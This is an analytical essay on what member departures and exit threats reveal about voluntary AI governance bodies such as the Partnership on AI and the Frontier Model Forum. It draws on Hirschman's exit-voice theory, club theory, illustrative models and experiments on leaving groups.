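# What member departures reveal about voluntary AI governance bodies

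## Voluntary AI governance bodies and how members leave them

Voluntary AI governance bodies are organisations and agreements through which companies, campaign groups, universities and governments set norms for artificial intelligence. Members may join and leave without breaking a law. Some bodies write guidelines, some give competitors a private channel to warn each other about dangerous model behaviour, and a few check whether members keep their promises. A multistakeholder body takes members from several groups, such as companies, universities and civil society (non-profits independent of companies and governments), while an industry body takes only companies.

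Because membership is voluntary, leaving is one of the few sanctions a member has. A campaign group's departure may embarrass the companies that stay, while a large company's may deprive the body of funding and perhaps of its purpose. Outsiders then have to work out whether the body is failing, or whether the member no longer wants to keep its promises or just has a tight budget. A further question for AI safety is whether the threat of leaving strengthens shared commitments or makes them meaningless.

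### Why organisations join

Members mostly explain why they joined in press releases, so their stated motives should be treated with some caution. Still, some openly mention reputation. When Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in September 2016, Amazon's director of machine learning said in a statement printed by Fortune (2016) that the group would help "improve customer trust and benefit society". A company remaking itself has more to gain from joining. AppLogic Networks, known as Sandvine until March 2025, became an observer at the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a human-rights body, that November, after changing owners and promising to concentrate on democracies, according to GNI's *GNI Welcomes New Observer Member* (2025).

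Information is probably worth more to an AI company than goodwill. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most capable AI models, agreed to share findings about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged, among other things, collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

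Members also get to help write rules. The Partnership on AI offers its partners a role in developing industry guidelines and in "educating public policymakers". It said at its launch that it did not intend to lobby, and the Frontier Model Forum has a policy against lobbying, but there is little difference between educating policymakers and lobbying them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page includes five formal comments to US government bodies and one appearance before a House subcommittee. A company that helped draft the industry's definitions has an obvious advantage if a regulator later adopts them.

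Critics suspect a fourth motive, avoiding regulation, which members seldom admit. The newest case only partly fits this suspicion. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Their plan is therefore not quite avoidance, though they could still use their own body later as an argument against stricter law.

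The proposed AI authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, but the comparison makes the authority look harder to leave than it would be. US law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, so a broker cannot quit and keep trading with the public. An AI company could quit the new authority and carry on as before, unless customers or governments made membership a condition of doing business.

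### Three bodies

The Partnership on AI is a multistakeholder body with more than 140 partner organisations in 17 countries, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF. By its own figures for 2025, companies supply 53% of its revenue and philanthropy 47%. In May 2026 it received a further $500,000 from a group of philanthropic funders. Its board approves every new partner, and each for-profit partner makes an annual charitable contribution, but under the rules in its *Transparency and Governance*, directors do not decide what its research concludes. The Partnership relies on persuasion to influence what organisations do. Eighteen supporters of its guidance on synthetic media (AI-generated images, sound and video) submitted case studies, but this holds them only mildly accountable because they supply the cases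 themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller, but a larger share of its members are major AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its director listed the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Members fund the Forum through fees and fill its board. Operating revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). That is very little money for companies of this size, so the fee can hardly be why any of them stays or leaves.

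Joining the Frontier Model Forum takes more than paying the fee. The Forum's *Membership* page requires a company to be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, to acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety and society, to publish guidelines for evaluating those risks, and to show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. The page includes no procedure for checking that members still meet these criteria or for removing those that don't.

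The Global Network Initiative deals with online freedom of expression and privacy and is not an AI body. Its record is useful because it is older than the other two, because Google, Microsoft and Facebook have all been members, and because it has rules for judging and expelling members. It has four membership groups: companies, civil society, investors and academics. Companies with higher revenue pay higher fees. Impala's *Global Network Initiative Inc*, an entry in a database of US non-profits, puts its 2024 budget at about $1.3 million.

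The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* requires a company to report on itself a year after joining and then undergo periodic independent assessment. The company chooses and pays an assessor from those the network has accredited. If the company falls short, the board can place it under "special review" or end its membership. Either step needs the votes of two-thirds of the full board, including at least half of the directors from each group. On a full board of thirteen (six company directors, three from civil society, two academics, one investor and an independent chair), that means nine votes, at least three of them from companies. Four company directors can therefore block the expulsion of a fellow company. Read literally, the rule also allows the one investor director to block it.

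Neither the Partnership nor the Forum lists an outside assessment of this kind among its conditions of membership. A company might leave the Global Network Initiative to avoid an assessment, but it could not leave the two AI bodies for that reason. This limits what departures from the Initiative can show about departures from the other two.

### The forms of leaving

Exit means ending one's membership of a body or one's signature to a commitment. The alternative is voice, which means trying to change the body from inside by argument, votes or complaint. The two meet in the exit threat, a statement, open or implied, that a member will leave unless something changes. Departures and near-departures take several forms:

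- Protest resignation, an exit announced in public with reasons that criticise the body or its members. A university centre explained its departure this way in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We’re Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), and the digital-rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in the same manner in 2020.
- Quiet exit, without a public statement. The Chinese search company Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 and is not on its current list of partners.
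- Withdrawal under political or legal pressure. The United States left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports human rights online, after a change of policy in Washington.
- Refusing to sign a new commitment. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- Signing only part of one. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted that code's chapter on safety and security and left the rest.
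- Suspension or expulsion, where the body acts and not the member. The Global Network Initiative's special review, followed by a vote to terminate, is a procedure of this type.

Refusing a new commitment is not strictly an exit, since the company keeps its existing memberships. It can have the same effect, though, if the new commitment contains the serious obligations. A company's absence from a new body does not prove that it refused to join. In July 2026 more than 30 companies joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, and *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (Uko, 2026) pointed out three that had not. Those companies may have refused, may not have been invited, or may join later. Similarly, Google and Meta were not among the signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but that alone does not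 show that they refused to sign.

When an employee resigns from a company, the company remains a member of any governance body it belongs to. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported Tulloch's decision to leave the company in September 2026, which did not end any membership Meta held. Under the Global Network Initiative's charter, a director who leaves an employer must give up the board seat, and the employer chooses a replacement. The exception is the academic group, which individuals may join in their own name, so one person's departure from that group is a member's exit.

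### What governs an exit, and what it costs

Accountable Now, a membership body for international non-profits, requires members that want to leave on 1 January to give written notice by 31 August, and asks them to state their reasons on a form. A member that misses the deadline owes the next year's fee. Rules like these cluster departures at one time of year, and a departure in January may reflect a decision made the previous summer.

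The Frontier Model Forum asks new members to commit to at least three years of financial support. If that condition applied to Amazon and Meta when they joined, their minimum terms end in May 2027, which would be a natural time for either to leave quietly. The Global Network Initiative offers companies a twelve-month trial as observers, which no organisation can repeat. According to its *Join GNI* page, an observer pays 30% of the full fee and joins the policy and learning work but not the accountability work. An observer that does not become a full member leaves at the end of the year without having to resign.

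The Global Network Initiative's charter lists many grounds for terminating full members but has no clause on how they can resign. The grounds include failing to pay dues and failing to attend meetings and activities for more than twelve months, so a member that quietly stops participating could eventually be expelled. A member that the board terminates must wait two years and fix its problems before it can reapply, but the charter sets no such wait for a member that resigns. A company that expects to lose a termination vote therefore has some reason to resign first, and an outsider who sees only the resignation may misread why the company left.

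The charter also forbids participants to disclose confidential discussions, or even that they took place. This may limit what participants can write in a resignation letter. But the stated penalty for participants is removal, which is little deterrent to someone who is leaving.

A member that leaves the Partnership on AI mainly loses the chance to help draft its guidance, because the Partnership publishes the finished guidance for anyone to read. A company leaving the Global Network Initiative loses its vote within its group and its public standing as a member. The Frontier Model Forum has the most to withhold. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) confirms that its private channel had so far run only among the six members, and a company outside it might learn late about an attack that works on its own models. But the Forum also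 plans to extend sharing to other frontier developers, which would be good for safety and would mean that members lose less by leaving.

### Discipline and hollowing out

When a member leaves a body or threatens to leave, the effect can be discipline or hollowing out. Discipline means that the body or its members keep or strengthen their commitments as a result. Hollowing out means that the body survives with weaker commitments or fewer important members. These terms are of little use unless someone can check whether they apply, and the bodies' documents suggest what to look for.

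Signs of discipline would include a rule amended as the departing member had asked, a new audit or a shorter gap between audits, a company placed under special review, or a member dropping the practice that caused the dispute. Signs of hollowing out would include a deleted deadline, a binding requirement changed to an aim, a longer gap between assessments, falling fee income, or the loss of a member whose conduct the rules were meant to govern. The effect of a departure also depends on the body's size. One departure from the Partnership on AI removes less than one per cent of its partners, while one from the Frontier Model Forum removes a sixth of its members and leaves nobody in the Forum who can speak for the departing company's models.

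A single exit can lead a body to tighten its rules and also remove the company that most needed them. A body that changes its charter a year after a member resigns may have planned the change anyway, so the order of events does not establish the cause. Better evidence is a specific demand, on record before the exit, that the body then met or rejected.

### The exits nobody sees

Protest resignations come with a letter. Quiet exits mostly do not, and the bodies have little reason to advertise them. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* celebrates 13 new partners and mentions no leavers, which leaves open whether there were none or several. The Global Network Initiative's membership news records the NYU centre's arrival in September 2014, then goes from an item of September 2015 to one of May 2017 with nothing on the centre's departure in between. (It also skips the seven telecom companies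 that became observers in the week the centre left, so the list is patchy about arrivals too.)

Membership counts can sometimes show whether anyone has left a voluntary body. The Frontier Model Forum began with four members, announced two more and still had six in June 2026, so nobody had left by then. Counts for larger bodies are harder to interpret. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry-backed body that develops shared standards for AI agents, announced in October 2026 that it had 305 members and that 60 had joined in the quarter, but its own breakdown of the newcomers adds up to 58. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) pointed out that the previous total of 247 plus 58 equals 305. If 60 did join, two members left without an announcement, but a counting error would explain the figures just as well.

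A member's silence can also be mistaken for a departure. In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks. Its announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, included supportive quotations from five of the six members but none from Meta. The missing quotation is not evidence that Meta had left or meant to leave.

The visible cases are therefore a biased sample. They overrepresent campaign groups and academics, who gain from publicity, relative to companies, which usually do not. They also underrepresent departures over unpaid invoices or changes of strategy, compared with disputes over principle. They miss threats to leave that worked, because a member that gets what it wanted stays and publishes no resignation letter. Nobody can calculate from these cases how often members leave AI bodies, or how often leaving changes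 anything.

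## What theory predicts about exits and exit threats

Quiet exits and successful threats leave few records, so an outsider needs some theory of when members leave and what their threats achieve. Most of that theory builds on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. Later authors turned parts of his argument into mathematical models, usually of citizens, firms or states. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for an AI body. The examples show how each argument works and how small a change in its assumptions can reverse its conclusion.

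### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman considered organisations whose quality is declining for reasons their managers could fix. Unhappy customers or members can leave or complain. When they leave, revenue falls, and managers learn that something is wrong even if nobody tells them what. But if too few people leave, managers notice nothing, and if everyone leaves at once, the organisation fails before it can recover. Hirschman therefore thought an organisation did best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns managers, and inert ones, whose money keeps it going while managers fix the problem.

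The people who are quickest to leave a declining organisation are often also the best at complaining. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The shippers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and the state covered the railway's losses, so neither complaints nor lost revenue pushed its managers to improve. State schools can suffer in the same way when the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools.

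A campaign group in the Partnership on AI is in a similar position to those shippers. The Partnership is funded by companies and philanthropic funders, so it loses little money directly when the group leaves, and it also loses a member that would have objected to the next weak draft. The exit helps only if funders, journalists or other partners react to it.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's account, is an attachment that delays exit and so gives complaints time to work. He also saw that it could trap people, because someone who leaves an organisation may still have to live with what it does. An AI safety group that resigns from a governance body, for example, still has to live with the models the body's other members release. Such a group may stay because it expects things to get worse without it, and that reason seems stronger as things get worse. Hirschman had in mind the US officials who privately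 opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. A campaign group's continued membership is therefore weak evidence that it approves of the body.

Economists have tested parts of Hirschman's argument on customers. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) used tweets sent to major US airlines and found that passengers complained more when service got worse. Its model predicts more complaints in concentrated markets, where passengers have fewer airlines to switch to. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) showed that theory alone leaves the link between competition and complaints ambiguous, but its data on local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture about that link.

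These results apply only loosely to AI bodies. An airline with millions of passengers hardly notices when one leaves, but the Frontier Model Forum would notice losing one of its six members. Passengers also seldom publish their reasons for changing airlines, whereas a member that resigns in protest uses exit and voice at once. This blurs the distinction between exit and voice that the theory depends on.

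### Paying for a shared reputation

Hirschman's customers pay for a product, whereas members of a voluntary body contribute mostly by changing how they behave. Club theory better describes what those members get in return. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) develops the theory for voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms promise to pollute less than the law allows. A club good is something many people can use at once but whose owner can exclude outsiders, like a golf course. In these programmes, the club good is the programme's reputation, which each member can use without using it up and which firms outside cannot claim.

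Most of the cost of membership usually comes from meeting the club's standards rather than paying the fee, but those standards also give the club its reputation. Stricter rules therefore improve the reputation while driving away firms that would spend more on compliance than they would gain. A club also needs ways to catch members who use its name but ignore its rules, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords": outside audits, disclosure and sanctions.

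Theory predicts that a member will leave when the burden of membership outweighs the benefit it gets from the club's reputation. The burden may grow because the club has tightened its rules or because the member now wants to do something they forbid. Or the reputation may fall because other members are cheating and membership no longer impresses anyone. An effective club will tend to lose members because the burden has grown, and a failing one because its reputation has fallen, but the two kinds of departure can look identical from outside.

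Potoski and Prakash also describe how a club can betray outsiders or its own members after firms have joined. Because reputations last, organisers can quietly weaken the standards and still benefit from the club's good name for a while. They think outsiders may especially suspect industry associations of doing this. Organisers can also tighten the rules on members for whom leaving has become expensive, and a firm that fears this may never join.

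Some evidence suggests that such clubs can work. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved compliance with government regulations. Firms choose whether to join, so the estimated effect depends on how well the analysis separates the standard's influence from the habits of firms that were already careful. Nash found that, among government-run environmental clubs, those offering the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to how the programmes were designed. The number of members, whether a handful or 140, is therefore poor evidence of whether a club works.

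Club theory assumes that outsiders reward members. Potoski and Prakash treat this as a separate problem, since the public may enjoy cleaner air without rewarding the firms responsible. This may be the theory's weakest assumption when applied to AI bodies. Few people probably check whether a chatbot's maker belongs to the Partnership on AI before using it, so the reward has to come from regulators, journalists, employees and business customers. If they offer little, members will accept only light obligations. The Frontier Model Forum depends less on public esteem, since a company that gains no reputational benefit from membership could still stay for the private information-sharing.

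### Easy exit as insurance

In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that the right to leave makes joining safe for some members. They study international organisations, where a small state may like the founding rules but fear that a majority will later change them at its expense. Their model has a core bloc that can push changes through and a weak bloc that cannot stop them without a veto.

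Suppose a weak member gains 5 units from joining, but would lose 3 units through legal trouble and damage to its reputation if it left without a recognised right to do so. The core can then impose changes that take up to 8 units from the member before it leaves. Because the member foresees that it could end up 3 units worse off than if it had never joined, it doesn't join. If the member has a free right to leave, the core can take at most 5 units, so joining cannot leave it worse off. If the member has a veto, it keeps all 5 units. The core prefers to offer the exit right because a veto would block every change it wants.

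In the model, an exit right guarantees only that the weak member does not lose by joining. The core can still take the whole benefit. Daßler and colleagues expect real majorities to take less, because norms restrain them and they do not know exactly how much a member will tolerate.

Their evidence comes from 264 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2014. Exit clauses appear in 39 of the 94 that decide unanimously, 70 of the 122 that decide by majority, and 37 of the 48 that give some members more votes than others. With controls for the issue, the founders' relative power and other differences, the predicted probability of an exit clause is almost 70% for organisations that don't require unanimity and 40% for those that do. That estimate covers only 171 organisations because of missing data.

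This fits the insurance theory, but it does not directly test whether easy exit encourages weak members to join. Daßler and colleagues compared the texts of founding treaties and did not count the weak states that joined because of an exit clause or stayed out because there wasn't one. They also do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders settle both in the same negotiation.

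Every member of a voluntary AI body has the legal right to leave, so only what a member loses by leaving varies. The Frontier Model Forum's three-year funding commitment raises that loss slightly, while the Global Network Initiative's trial year for observers reduces it almost to zero. Weak members, in Daßler and colleagues' sense, are those whom others can outvote, so even a large company could be weak in a body where campaign groups and academics hold most of the votes.

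The right to exit works as insurance, but it has a drawback when members are giving something up for each other's benefit. Daßler and colleagues call this a commitment problem, because a member can gain by leaving while the rest remain bound. Suppose several AI companies promise to delay a risky release. One of them values the agreement at 5 units but would gain 6 by launching while its rivals wait. If it is free to exit, it leaves, and the others presumably follow. The exit right made the promise safe to sign, but it also makes the promise nearly worthless, even for companies that would have liked to be bound if all the others were too.

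The International Criminal Court's founding treaty lets a state withdraw on a year's notice, but withdrawal does not free the state from cases already under way. A voluntary AI body could similarly require a company under assessment to finish the assessment after resigning. The body would have trouble enforcing this, but it could at least make any refusal public.

Daßler and colleagues also warn that exit rights can matter even when unused. In their model, the core knows how far it can go before another member would leave and stops there, so nobody has to threaten to leave. The Frontier Model Forum's unbroken membership is equally consistent with six contented companies and with a group that drops any proposal that would make one of the six leave.

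### How the leaver's identity changes the meaning

Club theory implies that good and bad bodies can both lose members, though probably not the same kinds of members. Campaign groups want strong rules, so they have most reason to leave when the rules are weak. Companies that find the rules expensive have most reason to leave when someone enforces them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much it matters which members leave.

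Suppose an outsider thinks a body is equally likely to be effective or ineffective. If a campaign group would resign with probability 0.3 from an ineffective body and 0.1 from an effective one, its resignation raises the probability that the body is ineffective from 50% to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If a company would leave with probability 0.05 from an ineffective body and 0.2 from an effective one, its exit instead lowers that probability from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2), or 20%.

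| Member | Chance it leaves an ineffective body | Chance it leaves an effective body | Probability of ineffectiveness if it leaves | Probability of ineffectiveness if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 44% |
| Company | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20% | 54% |

The last column shows how little an outsider learns when a member stays. Most members stay in most years whatever the body is like, so a full membership list should barely change anyone's view of the body.

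How much a resignation reveals depends only on the ratio between the two chances of leaving, and ordinary reasons for leaving push that ratio towards one. Suppose money troubles add 0.2 to the campaign group's chance of leaving in either case. The chances become 0.5 if the body is ineffective and 0.3 if it is effective, and the group's resignation raises the probability of ineffectiveness from 50% to about 63%. The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. On the original figures, someone who gave the body a 10% chance of being ineffective would move to 25% after the resignation and would still think the body was probably effective.

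Two departures from the same body are hard to combine as evidence because they are seldom independent. A company may leave because the campaign group's letter embarrassed it, and its departure then adds little information beyond the letter. If the campaign group and the company did leave for independent reasons, their exits would nearly cancel out, and the outsider's estimate would end at 43%.

The company's figures also depend on the assumption that an effective body is a burden to it. That is plausible for the Global Network Initiative, with its periodic assessments, but less so for the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. If a company is equally likely to leave an effective body and an ineffective one, its exit is no evidence of whether the body is effective, and an outsider who infers guilt from the exit is mistaken.

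*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) recasts Hirschman's argument as a game between a citizen and a government. If the citizen leaves, an observer can infer that the citizen had somewhere better to go, but not whether the government would have listened to a complaint. Complaining may have been hopeless, or it may not have seemed worth trying because it was so burdensome or leaving was so attractive. Likewise, a resignation from an AI governance body is better evidence about the member's alternatives than about the body's willingness to change.

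Members can also anticipate how outsiders will interpret their departure. A company that leaves to avoid the cost of compliance has reason to claim that the body was useless. Its behavior after leaving is harder to fake. The complaint is somewhat credible if the company keeps publishing the evaluations the body required, but if it stops the same month, it probably left because of the cost.

### When one exit leads to others

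The discussion so far has assumed that each member decides independently whether to leave. But the value of a club's name depends on who else uses it, so one departure can change how much every remaining member gains from staying. An exit cascade is a series of departures in which each makes the next more likely.

Consider a body with ten members. Each gains one unit for every member present, including itself, and member *i* gives up *i* − 0.5 units. With everyone present, each member gains 10 units, so member 1 comes out 9.5 ahead and member 10 only 0.5 ahead.

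If member 10 leaves, the other nine each gain 9 units. Member 9 bears the largest burden of the nine, 8.5 units, and still has a net gain of 0.5, so all nine stay.

If member 1, which has the least to complain about, leaves instead, all the others follow. Nine members again remain, but member 10 is now among them. It gains 9 and gives up 9.5, so it leaves. With eight members left, member 9 gains 8 and gives up 8.5, so it leaves too. The exits continue down the list until only member 2 remains, and it also leaves because it gives up 1.5 for a benefit of 1.

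By the same arithmetic, whichever member leaves first, everyone with higher costs follows and everyone with lower costs stays. If member 5 leaves first, members 10 to 6 follow in that order, and members 1 to 4 remain. The process can also run in reverse. If member 1 rejoined the empty body, it would be half a unit ahead even as the only member, and its return would make membership worthwhile for member 2, then member 3, and eventually all ten.

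One departure starts a collapse in this example partly because each member has barely enough reason to stay. If each member received one more unit of benefit that did not depend on the others, such as an early look at new rules, member 10 would stay after member 1 left. Two members would then have to leave at about the same time to start the collapse. Real members also take time to decide and may have already paid the year's fee, which could slow a collapse.

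The assumption that each additional member adds the same one unit is also doubtful. Potoski and Prakash agree that each new member adds to the value of a club's name, because more people come to recognise it, but they expect the returns to diminish. A club that everyone has joined cannot single out the leaders in its field. If nine members bring each participant the same 10 units as ten members do, member 1 can leave without anyone following. A body with over a hundred partners, like the Partnership on AI, can probably lose one without much effect on the rest. A departure from the much smaller Frontier Model Forum would probably affect the remaining members more.

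Members are also not interchangeable. A famous company's departure may matter more than those of five obscure ones, whatever their costs. And the model does not explain why member 1, which membership suits best, would leave. The cause has to come from outside, perhaps from a new owner or a hostile government. It is also hard to tell a true cascade from several members reacting to the same political pressure, as when large US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate body for banks, in quick succession. Such departures are a cascade only if the later members would have stayed had the first one stayed.

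### When a threat works

A member that threatens to leave would prefer to stay. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) treats exit as costly and lets an organisation's leaders prevent it by choosing a different policy. Preventing exit leaves a surplus for leaders and members to divide, and members who have a say in policy get a share of it. The leaders must still decide whether keeping the member is worth changing the policy.

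In Clark and colleagues' game, the government has taken something worth 1 unit from a citizen, who can leave, complain or put up with it. Putting up with it is worth 0 to the citizen and leaving is worth *E*. Complaining lowers the citizen's payoff by *c*. The government keeps the unit unless it gives way, and gains *L* if the citizen stays loyal. It gives way only if *E* is above 0, so that the citizen would leave, and *L* is above 1, so that keeping the citizen is worth more than keeping the unit.

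In Clark and colleagues' model, being able to leave is necessary for influence but not enough, because the organization must also depend on whoever might leave. They therefore dispute a common reading of Hirschman, in which the ability to leave is powerful in itself. A shop depends on its customers almost by definition, but a government may be quite happy to see a critic emigrate, and a voluntary body may be just as happy to lose a troublesome member.

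A member in the citizen's place might gain 0.3 by leaving or 1 by having its demand met, and lose 0.2 by complaining. A successful complaint is then worth 0.8. If the body values the member at 1.5, it agrees to the demand. If it values the member at only 0.8, it refuses. The member expects this refusal and leaves without complaining, because a failed complaint would only reduce the value of leaving from 0.3 to 0.1. If the member would instead lose 0.8 by complaining, even a successful complaint would be worth only 0.2, so it would leave quietly even from a body that would have agreed to its demand.

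Nobody in this game makes a threat that fails, because both sides know all the numbers. Real members do argue for months, lose and then resign. They may have misjudged how much the body needed them, or the body may have thought they were bluffing. Some may have expected to lose but argued anyway to create a record they could publish afterwards.

A member's threat to leave a voluntary body should work only if the member would be better off leaving than staying in an unchanged body, and if the body expects to lose more from the departure than from making the reform. The expected loss depends on whether another member can fill the place. Suppose the body would lose 10 units if the member left and was not replaced, and 4 units if it made the reform. If it has a 70% chance of finding an adequate replacement, its expected loss from the departure is 30% of 10, or 3 units, so it does nothing. It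 would take the threat seriously only if the chance of replacement fell below 60%.

Doubt about whether the member will leave weakens the threat further. With a 30% chance of replacement, the expected loss rises to 7, but only if the member is certain to leave. The body should still refuse unless it thinks the chance of departure is above about 57%. Governments, too, sometimes threaten to leave international bodies and then stay, often enough that political scientists have counted how many follow through.

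Campaign groups and companies differ most in how easily a body can replace them. Many non-profits could fill one campaign group's seat in a multistakeholder body, though perhaps with less expertise. Very few companies meet the Frontier Model Forum's requirement to build or deploy frontier models at scale. If the chance of replacing a frontier developer is 10%, the expected loss is 9 and the body concedes. Campaign groups can improve their position by threatening to leave together. If the chance of replacing them all then falls to 20%, the expected loss is 8.

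A reform made in response to an exit threat is not necessarily an improvement. Clark and colleagues point out that a government that responds to threats is not inherently good, since the people making them may be defending an unfair privilege. A campaign group might threaten to leave unless the body adds an audit, but a company could use the same threat to get an audit dropped. The members that are hardest to replace are often the ones the rules were meant to restrain. On these assumptions, exit threats should weaken an industry body's rules more often than they strengthen them, unless some of the irreplaceable members want strong rules.

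The simple model omits a reason to stand firm. Giving way once may invite another demand, so the body can lose well over 4 by conceding. If yielding to the frontier developer would bring two more demands of the same size, the body would lose 12 in total, more than the 9 it expects to lose by refusing, and it should let the company go. The model also treats the body as a single actor with a single set of interests. In practice, the staff may dread losing a member while some directors would welcome its departure, and a reform that barely burdens the organisation may heavily burden the companies with votes on its board.

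The ten-member example shows that a member's threat to leave can be less credible when its departure would matter more. Member 10 would lose only half a unit by leaving, so the others will readily believe its threat, but they would lose just one unit each if it left. If member 1 left, the other nine would lose 40.5 units between them, so they should be willing to concede a great deal to keep it. But member 1 would itself lose 9.5 units, so they have little reason to believe it would go. Its AI counterpart is a developer that already does most of what the rules require and so can comply at little extra cost. Such a company can push a body towards stricter rules only if it can convince the others that it would rather leave than endorse weak ones.

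## Experiments on leaving groups and on how the public judges it

Hirschman and the later modellers reasoned about how members would behave, while economists and political scientists have also observed people's decisions in experiments. They usually pay students to play games in which the group does best if everyone contributes but each player does best by letting the others contribute. Other researchers have used surveys to test how the public reacts when a country leaves an international organisation or when governments exclude campaign groups from negotiations. None of these experiments involved an AI governance body.

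### Whether cooperators leave first

Researchers can use a prisoner's dilemma to test Hirschman's worry about losing the most committed members. In this game, each player either cooperates, which lowers the player's own payoff and raises the others', or defects. A defector always earns more than a cooperator in the same group.

Suppose players can leave for a fixed payment of $5, and that a cooperator expects $4 from staying while a defector expects $7. Only the cooperators gain by leaving. A payment of $8 would also attract the defectors, but no payment would attract defectors alone. If players care only about money and have the same expectations of each other, an exit option should therefore cause a group to lose its cooperators.

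Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons tested this prediction in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (1984) and found instead that cooperators left no more often than defectors. There was some evidence that defectors were more likely to leave. The data suggested that cooperators often stayed when leaving would have paid them more, out of the same ethical or group-minded impulse that had presumably led them to cooperate. Cooperators were also more optimistic about how many others would cooperate, which would make staying look better to them, but Orbell and colleagues rejected this optimism as the explanation.

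This looks a lot like Hirschman's loyalty. It also happened in a game where leaving was unusually attractive, because a player who left escaped all the effects of the group's actions. A safety group that resigns from an AI body doesn't escape those effects, so it has even less to gain by leaving.

But the players could only cooperate, defect or leave, whereas a campaign group can also tell the press why it left. If the group thinks a public resignation will warn people about a bad body, the same impulse that kept cooperators in the game could lead it to resign.

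### Leaving as a threat

People may behave better if they know that others can walk away. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, separated this effect from the effect of letting people choose whether to join. They put students at the University of Nottingham into pairs and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep a token, which earned them 3 points, or put it into a shared account, which earned both members of the pair 2 points each. Each student earned 60 points if both kept everything and 80 if both contributed everything. A point was worth 15 pence, and each pair played only once.

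Some students had to play, some could refuse beforehand, and others could withdraw after seeing what their partner had contributed. If either partner refused or withdrew, both received a fixed payment.

| Option | Fixed payment | Students recruited | Students who chose a contribution | Average contribution | Contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68 | 68 | 22% | 43% |
| Refuse beforehand | 61 points | 92 | 68 | 22% | 50% |
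| Refuse beforehand | 70 points | 154 | 38 | 22% | 53% |
| Withdraw afterwards | 61 points | 68 | 68 | 47% | 25% |

The option to withdraw more than doubled average contributions, but the option to refuse made no difference, even when the payment was high enough that half the students took it.

Students had reason to fear a partner's withdrawal. A student who contributed all 20 tokens while their partner contributed none would earn 40 points, and the partner would earn 100. By withdrawing, the contributor could raise their own earnings to 61 points and cut the partner's to the same amount. Students earned more by withdrawing whenever their partner had contributed at most half as many tokens as they had. If everyone had cared only about points and known this about each other, the threat of withdrawal should have supported contributions of no more than two tokens each. The actual average was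 more than nine, and Nosenzo and Tufano found that students who withdrew did so mainly to retaliate against free-riders, who benefit from a group without contributing.

Students may also have contributed more because the option to withdraw insured them. A student who could withdraw was sure of at least 61 points, so contributing was no longer risky, much as an exit clause makes a treaty safer for a weak state to join. Nosenzo and Tufano think discipline mattered more than insurance, though their main comparison can't fully separate the two. The 47% includes what students offered before anyone withdrew, so some of it never reached the shared account.

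In the experiment, a single withdrawal cancelled the whole arrangement, which rarely happens in a voluntary body. The result applies better to agreements that end when one party leaves, such as a promise by two AI companies that each will delay a release as long as the other does.

The two experiments only partly support Hirschman's worry. Orbell and colleagues found that cooperators weren't quicker to leave, which counts against the idea that commitment itself drives people out. Nosenzo and Tufano's results fit the worry better, since the people who left were mostly reacting to partners who had let them down. Perhaps committed members tolerate a disappointing group for a while but leave once they can see that somebody is exploiting them. Neither experiment tested whether the people who leave are also the best at complaining, which is the other half of Hirschman's worry.

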